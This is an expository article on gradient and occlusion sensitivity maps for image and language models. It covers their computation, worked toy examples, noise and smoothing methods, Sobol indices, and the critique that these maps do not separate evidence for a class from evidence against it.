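# Sensitivity maps for neural networks and their limits as explanations

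## How gradient and occlusion maps are computed

A sensitivity map is a picture that marks the parts of an input, usually an image, where a change would most alter a neural network's classification. People who build or audit image classifiers use these maps to find out what a classification depended on, such as the dog in a photograph or the grass behind it. Many papers call them saliency maps. "Heatmap" is a broader term for any picture that gives each part of an input an importance value, whatever the method.

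Two methods of making sensitivity maps for deep image classifiers date from 2013 and are still used. The gradient method takes the derivative of the network's output with respect to each pixel. The occlusion method covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Researchers disagree about how far either kind of map explains a classification, because many maps do not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and because one number per pixel does not show how the network processes the image's content. Judging these objections requires knowing fairly exactly what the numbers in a map represent.

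### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue brightness. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this literature, therefore comes to 150,528 numbers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a typical network for such images, with eight layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, and most layers then replace every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). They set the weights by training the network on 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection.

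The last layer produces one number for each of the 1,000 classes. These numbers are the class scores, or logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

If three classes have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their softmax probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores (*Beyond Softmax*, 2025).

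A map can track either the class score or the probability. The probability of "dog" may rise because the score for "dog" rose or because the score for "cat" fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the score for this reason when they generated artificial images to represent a class, and they found that using the probability made the images less clear. The derivative of $P_c$ with respect to the class's score is $P_c(1-P_c)$, which equals 0.25 at a probability of one half but only about 0.001 at 0.999. A map of the probability therefore also fades when the classifier is most confident. *GAUGE* (2026), a paper on classifying from several kinds of data, derives a similar result for the logarithm of the probability and uses the class score instead, because the score's derivative does not shrink in this way.

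The derivative for one pixel value measures how the class score responds to a small change in that value when all the others stay fixed. It is the limit of the change in score divided by the change in pixel value, as the latter shrinks to zero. If the derivative is 2, raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02, and if it is −2, the score falls by about the same amount. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each of the 150,528 pixel values.

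Backpropagation computes the derivatives of the network's output with respect to all the pixel values together, whereas estimating them by changing each value slightly would take a separate run of the network for each. A forward pass runs the image through the network and stores the intermediate values. A backward pass then starts from the output and multiplies derivatives layer by layer, following the chain rule of calculus, until it reaches the pixels. Developers use the same procedure in training to work out how to adjust the weights. To make a map, they hold the weights fixed and continue the calculation back to the image.

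On the backward pass, a ReLU whose output was zero blocks the derivative. The online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives an example in its chapter *Saliency Maps*. Four ReLU units receive the values 1, 0, −1 and −10 on the forward pass, so only the first has a nonzero output. On the backward pass they receive the derivatives 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, and all but the 0.4 are set to zero. A pixel connected to the output only through inactive units therefore gets a derivative of zero, even if a larger change to it would activate one of them.

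### Gradient maps

An early version of the method kept the sign of each derivative. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, wanted an explanation of single predictions that would work for any classifier, neural network or not. For a classifier that gives an input $x$ the probability $p(x)$ of belonging to the positive one of two classes, they defined the explanation of a particular input $x_0$ as the local gradient of that probability:

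$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\,\big|_{x=x_0}$$

The gradient has one entry for each input feature. An entry is positive if slightly increasing the feature would raise the predicted probability, and negative if it would lower it. The magnitude of the entry gives the strength of the effect.

They tried a variant on 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits, using a support vector machine to separate twos from eights. This classifier doesn't output probabilities, so they fitted a probability model to imitate it. The two disagreed on 2% of the test digits. They then took the gradient of the probability that the digit was *not* in its assigned class. In their pictures, negative entries are black and positive ones are white. On a well-formed two, black lines appear where an eight has ink and the two has none, while white spots fall on ink that would have to be removed to make an eight. Each map shows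 how to change the pixels to make the digit more like the other one, although for several test digits these changes did not lead all the way to the other digit.

Baehrens and colleagues also described a case where the method fails. They drew three clusters of points side by side, with the middle cluster belonging to a different class from the outer two. Only horizontal position affects the classification, but the gradient is zero at the centre of the middle cluster because the class probability peaks there. Second derivatives can still identify the horizontal axis as the relevant one, but not a direction along it. They do not help where the probability is completely flat.

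Simonyan and colleagues brought the gradient to deep networks trained on ImageNet. Their argument starts from a classifier simple enough to read directly. Suppose the score of class $c$ were linear in the image $I$:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$$

The classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant $b_c$. The size of a pixel's weight then measures its importance for the class. A deep network is nothing like this over the whole range of possible images. But close to one given image $I_0$, a straight-line approximation (the first-order Taylor expansion) holds:

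$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the derivatives of the class score at $I_0$. Unlike the weights of a linear classifier, they differ from image to image, and each set is accurate only near its own image. Simonyan and colleagues also interpret a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs little change to affect the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object.

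From there the recipe is short. A forward pass computes the class scores, and one backward pass from the score of the chosen class gives $w$. For a grey-scale image, the value of the map at row $i$ and column $j$ is the absolute value of the derivative there. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel $k$, and the map keeps the largest absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| w_{ijk} \right|$$

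A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 for red, green and blue thus gets the value 0.5. For their published pictures, Simonyan and colleagues computed maps this way for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged them.

Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so derivatives of −0.5 and +0.5 appear equally bright. The resulting map is unipolar, meaning that its values have only one sign, and support for a class looks the same as opposition to it. Taking the maximum across the colour channels also discards which colour the classifier was sensitive to and the derivatives in the other two channels.

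Neither step is mathematically necessary, and *Saliency Maps* gives a signed display as an equally good option. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) keeps the sign when studying networks that trace blood vessels in three-dimensional images. It interprets positive values as pushing the output towards "vessel" and negative ones as pushing it towards "background". That interpretation needs some care, because the sign of a derivative shows whether the output would rise or fall if the spot became brighter. The fur of a black cat could well have negative derivatives for "cat" because paler fur would make it a less typical black cat.

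### Occlusion maps

Zeiler and Fergus started from a practical question: does a network that labels a photograph correctly respond to the object, or to its surroundings? They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, ran the network on the result and noted the probability of the correct class. Then they moved the square and did it again, until it had been everywhere. Their map shows the recorded probability at each position of the square, so low values mark the sensitive places. In one of their examples, a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply when the square hides the dog's face. (They also recorded which label came out on top at each position, which is useful for studying errors.)

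Later authors usually plot the drop instead of the remaining probability. Write $f_c(x)$ for the output for class $c$, either its score or its probability, and $x_R$ for the image with region $R$ covered. The drop is

$$\Delta_c(R) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_R)$$

When positions of the patch overlap, several drops apply to the same pixel. The common solution is to average the drops over all patch positions that cover the pixel (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*).

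The drop can be negative. In an aerial photograph that Klotz and colleagues tested, the classifier's output for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99 after they covered some of the farmland with a black rectangle, a drop of −0.09. *Grad-CAM* (2016) colours its occlusion maps blue where covering a region lowers the score for "tiger cat" and red where covering it raises the score, and suggests that red regions may contain something that resembles another class. Occlusion maps are therefore signed unless someone removes the sign afterwards. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) did so for one analysis, shifting its maps until no value was negative in order to measure how spread out they were.

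The meaning of a negative drop is less certain. The covered region may have counted against the class, or the patch may have added something that counts for it. Klotz and colleagues favour the second explanation for their farmland, noting that the output was still 0.38 when black covered most of the image.

Making an occlusion map requires choosing the size of the patch, the step between its positions (the stride) and what to fill it with. Zeiler and Fergus specify only the fill when describing their procedure, but later evidence indicates that all three choices affect the map.

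The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which the person making the map may not know in advance. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball on an empty background of 224 by 224 pixels and made maps with patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all produced a blank map, because enough of the ball stayed visible that the classification didn't change. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch and ended up larger than the ball. On 1,735 ordinary photographs, they found that occlusion maps were more sensitive to large changes in patch size than two other kinds of heatmap were to changes in their own settings.

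This problem is worse in aerial images, Klotz and colleagues explain, because fields or forest can fill most of the frame, so a small patch leaves much of the same thing visible. Very small patches can also produce maps that are hard to interpret. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) refined plain occlusion by replacing single pixels with values drawn to fit their surroundings. Unexpectedly, the classifier reacted even to these changes, but the pattern of positive and negative values was hard to make sense of. *Grad-CAM* compared six patch sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness, a choice based on how the map looks rather than whether it is right.

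The main effect of a smaller stride is a more detailed map that takes longer to compute. A 29-pixel patch that moves one pixel at a time has 196 × 196 positions in a 224 × 224 image, so a single map needs 38,416 forward passes. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, called dense sliding prohibitively slow and moved the patch three pixels at a time. That still requires 66 × 66, or 4,356, forward passes and gives a coarse map, which they enlarged to the size of the image by interpolation. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), perturbing every pixel separately can take several hours per image. A gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass, and Bau (2024), in his course notes *Salience Maps*, presents gradient methods as a response to this difference in speed. Occlusion, however, needs only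 the classifier's outputs, so it works even when the weights are inaccessible.

The fill, called a baseline, is the hardest choice because it has to stand for "nothing there", and no colour represents absence in a network's input. Grey has some justification, since many classifiers first subtract the average colour of their training images from the input. For ImageNet that average is a mid-grey, so a grey patch reaches the first layer as zeros. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists alternatives that researchers have tried, including other fixed colours, stretched copies of the neighbouring pixels, blurring and random values. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) found in their experiments that the colour of the patch changes which regions seem important. They recommend random pixels as an option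 because convolutional networks respond strongly to edges, and a uniform square might introduce new ones.

Agarwal and Nguyen measured how well four fills remove an object. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, replaced the bird in each and had a separate classifier label the results. The classifier labelled 92.3% of the untouched photographs correctly. It still got 26.4% right with the bird blurred and 13.3% with the bird greyed out, no doubt partly because the bird's outline remained visible. Accuracy fell to 8.9% when the bird was replaced by an inpainting model, a network that fills a gap with plausible background, and to 4.4% with random noise. Noise lowered accuracy the most, but the test does not distinguish a fill that only removes the bird from one that also confuses the classifier.

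Another of their examples suggests how large that confusion can be. The probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.391 when a grey patch hid part of the car. It fell to 0.003 when the car was instead left visible and grey covered irregular pieces of the background, which is how the heatmap method LIME masks images. The classifier had probably never been trained on images like the second one, so its output there is very weak evidence that the background matters more than the car.

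Some fills contain information that the classifier responds to. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) gave a classifier only the baseline image, and for some popular baselines the classifier assigned a class with high probability. Also, if a region already has the colour of the patch, covering it changes nothing, so the region gets a low value however important it is, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) observes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no method of this general kind is free of such assumptions, and that authors should report theirs along with the heatmap. This seems a minimal requirement, since two people with the same photograph and the same network can get different maps by choosing different greys.

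### The same image by both methods

A gradient concerns an infinitesimal change to each pixel separately. An occlusion is one particular large change to a whole group of pixels at once. The relation between them is easiest to see where the class score is linear, with weight $w_i$ on pixel $i$. If the patch replaces each pixel value $x_i$ with a fill value $b_i$, the score drops by

$$\Delta_c(R) = \sum_{i \in R} w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

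For a linear model, the gradient map shows the slopes $w_i$. The occlusion map multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel's value and the fill value, then sums these products over the patch. The two maps can therefore rank pixels differently even in this simple case. In a deep network, the slopes also change as the pixels go from their original values to the fill value.

A toy classifier makes the difference concrete. Take an image of four pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and let the score of some class be

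$$S = 4 - 4h - 2x_3 + 3x_4, \qquad h = \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

Here $h$ is a single ReLU unit, adapted from an example in *Saliency Maps*. It lowers the class score by up to 4 points when the first two pixels are dark, and it outputs zero once their combined brightness reaches 1. In this image their combined brightness is 1.7, so $h$ is zero and the score is 4 − 1 + 0.6 = 3.6.

The backward pass gives −2 for pixel 3 and 3 for pixel 4. A derivative of −4 arrives at $h$, but the unit is off and nothing gets through to pixels 1 and 2. The gradient is therefore 0, 0, −2 and 3, and Simonyan's absolute value turns it into a map of 0, 0, 2 and 3. (Had the map tracked the probability instead, against a single rival class with a score of 0, the probability would be 0.97 and every derivative would shrink to about a fortieth of its size.)

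The occlusion map gives the drop in the score when each pixel is covered with black, one at a time. With pixel 1 covered, $h$ becomes 0.2 and the score falls by 0.8 to 2.8. The table also gives the drops for a white patch one pixel wide and a black patch two pixels wide. The wider patch moves one pixel at a time, and each pixel's value is the average drop over the positions that cover it.

| Pixel | Brightness | Derivative | Gradient map | Drop, black, 1 pixel wide | Drop, black, 2 pixels wide | Drop, white, 1 pixel wide |
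|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2 | 2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −2.4 |

Pixels 1 and 2 are zero in the gradient map, yet covering both with a black patch lowers the score by 4.0 points, more than the whole score of 3.6. Covering either one alone lowers it by only a fraction of that, because the other pixel nearly makes up for the loss. Pixel 4 has the steepest slope but is already close to black, so a black patch barely changes its brightness. With the wider patch, its value in the occlusion map becomes negative only because the one patch position that reaches it also covers pixel 3. With a white patch, the values for pixels 3 and 4 change sign, and those for pixels 1 and 2 become zero because both pixels are already bright enough to keep $h$ switched off.

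## The case for sensitivity maps

The gradient map and the occlusion map of the four-pixel image differ, but each measures a different quantity exactly. Much of the case for sensitivity maps rests on this exactness. For small enough changes, the gradient map shows which pixels need to change the least to affect the class score the most. This is a fact about the network, and anyone with the weights can check it without first deciding what counts as an explanation.

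The maps also require very little. Simonyan and colleagues stress that they used no annotation beyond the class labels from training, so nobody had to draw boxes or outlines around objects. Neither method needs a second model that imitates the first, like the one Baehrens and colleagues used for their digits, so there is no risk of explaining an inaccurate imitation.

Another advantage of occlusion is that it is an experiment. Covering the dog's face with the grey square caused the drop in the probability of "pomeranian", whether by hiding the face or by adding grey, and no approximation was involved.

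### Finding the object

Simonyan and colleagues expected sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Entrants had five guesses per image, each consisting of a class and a box around the object, and an image counted as an error if none of the five was right. The team computed a gradient map for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes. They took the object's colours from the most sensitive 5% of pixels and the background's colours from the least sensitive 30%. GraphCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, then used these colours to divide the image into object and background, and the team drew the box around the largest connected region of object pixels.

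This gave an error of 46.4%. The winning system, which was trained for localisation, had an error of 29.9%. But a fully supervised system of an older type, which Simonyan's group had entered the year before, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset. Some of the 46.4% must also be due to the classifier, since its top five classes didn't include the right one for 17.7% of validation images. So a network trained without bounding boxes contained a good deal of information about where objects are, and the gradient recovered some of it.

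It is much less clear that the maps explain any classification. Simonyan and colleagues added the colour segmentation because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, and a bounding box has to enclose all of it. If the classifier recognised a car by its wheel, a map of the wheel alone would explain the classification better than a map of the whole car, even though it would produce a worse box.

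In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) add that localisation tests are unreliable when the classifier is wrong, because the cause of the error may lie outside the object and a map that correctly marks it loses points. Such tests also assume that networks use the same parts of an image as people do, which Fel and colleagues think is probably false. Their own figures suggest a third problem, which is that always choosing the centre of the image can score nearly as well as some gradient maps. On the Pascal VOC photographs, they counted how often the highest value in a map fell inside the box around the object. Gradient maps succeeded 76.3% of the time for one network and 72.3% for another, compared with 69.6% for the centre of the image. The gap was wider on a subset of difficult images, at about 57%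 against 42%.

Zeiler and Fergus came closer to an explanation when they used occlusion maps to ask whether a network relies on the object or its surroundings. They concluded that the network was "highly sensitive to local structure in the image" and did not rely only on the broad scene. In one photograph, of a car with writing on it, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to the writing, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The occlusion map separated what affected the classification from what only produced strong activity inside the network. The figure's three photographs are enough to show that the network can depend on objects, but too few to indicate how often the background matters.

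### Why gradient maps are noisy

A plain gradient map of a photograph is likely to look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows one for a gazelle in which bright pixels are scattered across the picture and match the animal only roughly. The paper considers two explanations. The map may be accurate, and the scattered pixels may really be important to the network, strange as that seems. Or the derivative may change so rapidly with small changes to the image that its value at any single image means little.

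The second explanation follows fairly naturally from the use of ReLU units. As long as the same units stay on and the same ones stay off, a network built from ReLUs and weighted sums is linear and its gradient is constant. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps. In the toy classifier, the derivatives for pixels 1 and 2 are 0 until their combined brightness falls below 1, and then they are suddenly 4. A real network has a vast number of units, and hence a vast number of places where the gradient can jump. (Many vision transformers, a newer type of image network, use smooth activation functions instead, according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), so their gradients have no sudden jumps of this kind.)

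Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values while gradually adding a tiny amount of noise to a photograph. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image correctly. But the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues explain why depth makes this worse. They built networks that turn one number into another, with 200 ReLU units per layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

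The correlation between the gradients for two inputs falls with depth because each gradient is a sum over all paths through the network whose units are on, and the two inputs share a smaller fraction of these paths in deeper networks. Suppose half the units in each layer are on for any given input, and a quarter are on for both of two inputs. Then each layer halves the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. After $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. With a common form of rescaling, it falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$ and is still 0.1 at 100 layers.

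This analysis applies to untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. Two nearly identical images also share more than a quarter of their active units. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect noisy gradients, but it doesn't show how much of the speckle in a trained network's map comes from this effect.

Some of the speckle may be accurate. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. In their view, methods that smooth the map in effect explain a surrogate model, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy an "explanation gap".

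### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Write $g_c(x)$ for the gradient of the class score at image $x$. SmoothGrad computes

$$\hat{g}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh sample of random noise, added independently to every pixel value. They found that maps looked best when the standard deviation $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, although the ideal level varied between images. They saw little further change beyond 50 samples. A map thus takes about 50 forward and backward passes, still far fewer than a dense occlusion map needs.

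The averaging changes the question. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average, provided the signs are kept, estimates the exact gradient of a different function:

$$\tilde{S}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[S_c(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

A plain gradient map shows which pixels would most alter an image's score, while a SmoothGrad map shows which would most alter the average score of noisy copies of that image. More noise makes the map steadier but less specific to the original image. The noise level $\sigma$ therefore affects what the map measures and ought to be reported with it.

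The SmoothGrad paper evaluates its maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad maps looked consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, but there was no correct answer to compare them with. The paper presents its explanation of the noise as a conjecture and allows that the method might work for other reasons, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

Averaging also helps little when a unit is far from switching on. In the toy image, 20% noise pushes the combined brightness of pixels 1 and 2 below 1 in fewer than one sample in a hundred, so their SmoothGrad values are about 0.03, while pixels 3 and 4 keep their values of 2 and 3.

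Averaging over different inputs, instead of noisy copies of one input, gives a map for a whole class. Vilamala, Madsen and Hansen (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Interpretable Analysis of EEG Sleep Stage Scoring*, turned recordings of brain activity into pictures of frequency against time and trained a network to recognise five stages of sleep. They averaged the absolute gradients of the training loss over one person's recordings of each stage. The map for wakefulness was bright at 8–12 Hz, the rhythm that sleep specialists associate with being awake, and the map for the second stage was bright around 12–15 Hz, where bursts characteristic of that stage occur. This is better evidence than a box around a gazelle, because the manual for scoring sleep defines the stages partly by these frequencies. The published maps come only from the person whose sleep the network classified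 best.

### Joint effects of regions

Changing one region at a time can miss the importance of regions that substitute for each other. Fel and colleagues give the example of a face, where hiding just one eye or just the mouth may barely matter, but hiding both matters a lot. Pixels 1 and 2 of the toy image behave like this. Fel and colleagues address this with Sobol indices, which physicists and economists use to divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs.

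Their method lays a grid of 11 by 11 regions over the image and gives each region $i$ a random number $m_i$ between 0 and 1. Each region then fades towards a baseline colour, completely at 0 and not at all at 1. Running the network on many such images produces a spread of outputs $f_c$, and two indices describe what region $i$ has to do with that spread:

$$F_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[f_c \mid m_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(f_c)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(f_c \mid m_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_c)}$$

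The first-order index $F_i$ is the share of the variance that region $i$ accounts for alone. The total index $T_i$ is the share that remains, on average, once the fading of every other region ($m_{\sim i}$) is fixed, so it also includes region $i$'s interactions with other regions. A large difference between the two indices indicates that the region's effect depends on what else is visible.

Applied to the toy image, with each pixel either left alone or turned black at equal odds, the indices reverse the order of the gradient map:

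| Pixel | Gradient map | SmoothGrad, 20% noise (absolute value) | Drop, black, 1 pixel wide | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −1.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Pixels 1 and 2 now have much higher indices than the others, and their total indices exceed their first-order indices because each can partly substitute for the other. Pixels 3 and 4 act independently, so each one's total index equals its first-order index.

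Fel and colleagues used 3,936 forward passes per image, which took about 6 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for a gradient map. Their method needed about half as many passes as RISE, an earlier method that also covers many regions at random, and did slightly better in deletion tests. Variance is never negative, so the indices cannot distinguish a region that raises the score from one that lowers it. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes its sign from ordinary occlusion.

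Fading many regions at once also produces inputs very different from the original. For text, Fel and colleagues' method deletes half the words on average. On film reviews, leaving out one word at a time identified influential words better than the Sobol indices did, and the indices did as well only when the method deleted fewer words.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both methods, often as part of a larger method. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies SmoothGrad and blurred patches to agents that learn by trial and error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad, with settings close to the original ones, to clean up maps of which pixels in a training image influenced a later prediction. Other researchers try to improve the network instead of the map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*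 (2026) reports that adversarial training, in which the network also learns from deliberately disturbed images, makes plain gradient maps sparser and more stable when the input changes. However, after this training the maps could change even when the scores hardly did. Smoothing the network's internal features was meant to reduce this side effect.

Much of the recent work concerns language models, where the parts of the input are tokens (words or pieces of words). A token cannot become slightly brighter, but the model represents each one as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the output has a derivative with respect to those. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, carry the 2013 gradient map over almost unchanged. Their Semantic Scope gives token $t$, with embedding $x_t$, the influence

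$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial z_{\text{target}}}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert_2$$

where $z_{\text{target}}$ is the score of a possible next word. They used it to look for political bias in a small Llama model. The token "Columbia" had the most influence on the prediction that a person was "liberal", and "the South" on the prediction "conservative".

Two related measures, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope, track a token's influence on the whole distribution of next words and on the model's confidence, respectively. Liu and colleagues tested six models on two datasets by removing the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how far the probability of the correct word fell. The better of these two measures significantly beat established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Semantic Scope, which derives directly from the image method, had a better average than the gradient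 methods in only six. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that all three measures are local approximations. The measures also describe sensitivity without reference to the model's internal structure.

Other results for gradients in language models are less favourable. *TracLLM* (2025) found gradients too noisy to trace an answer back to particular texts in a long prompt. *GrAInS* (2025) compared ways of choosing which tokens to act on when steering a model's behaviour, and preferred Integrated Gradients to plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

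For language models, the equivalent of occlusion is to remove one part of the prompt and measure how much less probable the model's response becomes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses these scores to separate passages the model relied on from those whose content it had already learned in training. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses, including crediting sources, pruning unnecessary context and detecting some poisoning attacks. However, the text that remains after a deletion may no longer make sense, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) observes.

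The other difficulty is the amount of computation, since a prompt with $n$ parts needs $n$ extra runs. Gradients take less computation, but Liaw and colleagues warn that they can fail when parts of the prompt interact or when a local slope underestimates the effect of a deletion. Their algorithm combines gradients with higher derivatives in random directions. If the higher-order terms of the model's Taylor expansion shrink fast enough, it estimates the effect of every deletion with a number of runs that depends on the required accuracy, not the length of the prompt. They tried it on a question with twelve passages, only one of which contained the answer, and removing that passage lowered the probability of the response the most. They concede that with so few passages, it may be quicker to leave out each one in turn.

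## The objection that the maps do not separate evidence for from evidence against

Sensitivity maps are meant to show which pixels or words would alter a network's output if they were slightly different or missing. Someone who asks why a network classified a photograph as a rooster may instead want to know what in the photograph counted towards "rooster" and what counted against it. Between 2015 and 2017, a group of researchers based mainly in Berlin, including Wojciech Samek, Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller, argued that sensitivity maps do not answer this question. They offered an alternative, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class score among the pixels.

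In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) make this objection in two parts. First, the usual gradient map is unipolar, so it loses the direction of the change. Second, even if a map keeps its signs, a derivative explains a variation of the score, not the score itself. It indicates which change would make a picture more or less like a car, whereas an explanation in their sense would identify "what speaks for the presence of a car in the image".

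Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, make the point about variation precise. They use the squared derivative as a pixel's value, which is another way of removing the sign. For a score $f$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$, these values add up to the squared length of the gradient:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 = \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

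The map divides the steepness of the score among the pixels. Two images with the same score can therefore have maps with very different totals, and if an image's score is high but barely changes when its pixels change slightly, the values in its map are close to zero.

The complaint about signs is slightly older. *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* (2014) examines networks that recognise artificial images of numerals. Some edges help identify a numeral by being present, and others by being absent. The paper's method gave these two groups opposite signs, but the standard sensitivity map did not.

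### The rooster and the medical text

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the objection with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The network classifies it correctly, and a heatmap marks the bird's red comb and wattle as the basis for the classification. They argue that a sensitivity map would mark the flowers, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would restore the hidden part of the bird and most probably raise the score.

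The example clearly shows the difference between the two questions, but it overstates what a derivative measures. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, while restoring the hidden feathers would take a large, coordinated change to many. The flowers will be bright in a gradient map only if tiny changes to their pixels in the existing photograph would sharply change the score. An occlusion map would probably leave them dark, since a grey patch over the flowers uncovers none of the bird, whereas a patch over the comb hides something the network relies on.

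The other example is a text from a collection of newsgroup posts, which a network correctly assigned to the medical group sci.med. Both a sensitivity map and LRP highlighted words such as "sickness", "body" and "discomfort". The text also contains the words "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which are evidence for the group sci.space instead. LRP gave these words negative values, so a reader can see that the network chose the right topic despite contrary evidence. The sensitivity map didn't distinguish the two kinds of word. This example is stronger than the rooster, because a reader of the sensitivity map could easily conclude that the word "astronaut" had counted towards sci.med.

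Even a signed map of the sci.med score can miss contrary evidence. If "Shuttle" raises the sci.space score but does not change the sci.med score, the probability of sci.med falls, because softmax computes it from all the scores. The map still gives the word a value of zero, because the word contributes nothing to the sci.med score. Showing which words favour one topic over the other requires a map of the difference between their scores.

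### Sensitivity and contribution in numbers

A classifier with three inputs is enough to show both parts of the objection. Let the class score be

$$S = 4a - 2b + 5c$$

and let the input have $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$. The features $a$ and $b$ are present, $c$ is absent, and the score is 4 − 2 + 0 = 2.

The derivatives are 4, −2 and 5, so a map of magnitudes is (4, 2, 5). It ranks $c$ first, although $c$ is absent and adds nothing to the score, and it doesn't show that $b$ counts against the class. Restoring the signs fixes the problem with $b$ but leaves $c$ at the top. That ranking is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since a small increase in $c$ would raise the score more than the same increase in $a$, but it is wrong as an account of where the 2 points came from.

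For that, one can multiply each derivative by the value of its input, a method known as gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

The result is (4, −2, 0), which sums to the score of 2. Each value is now a contribution, the share of the score credited to one input.

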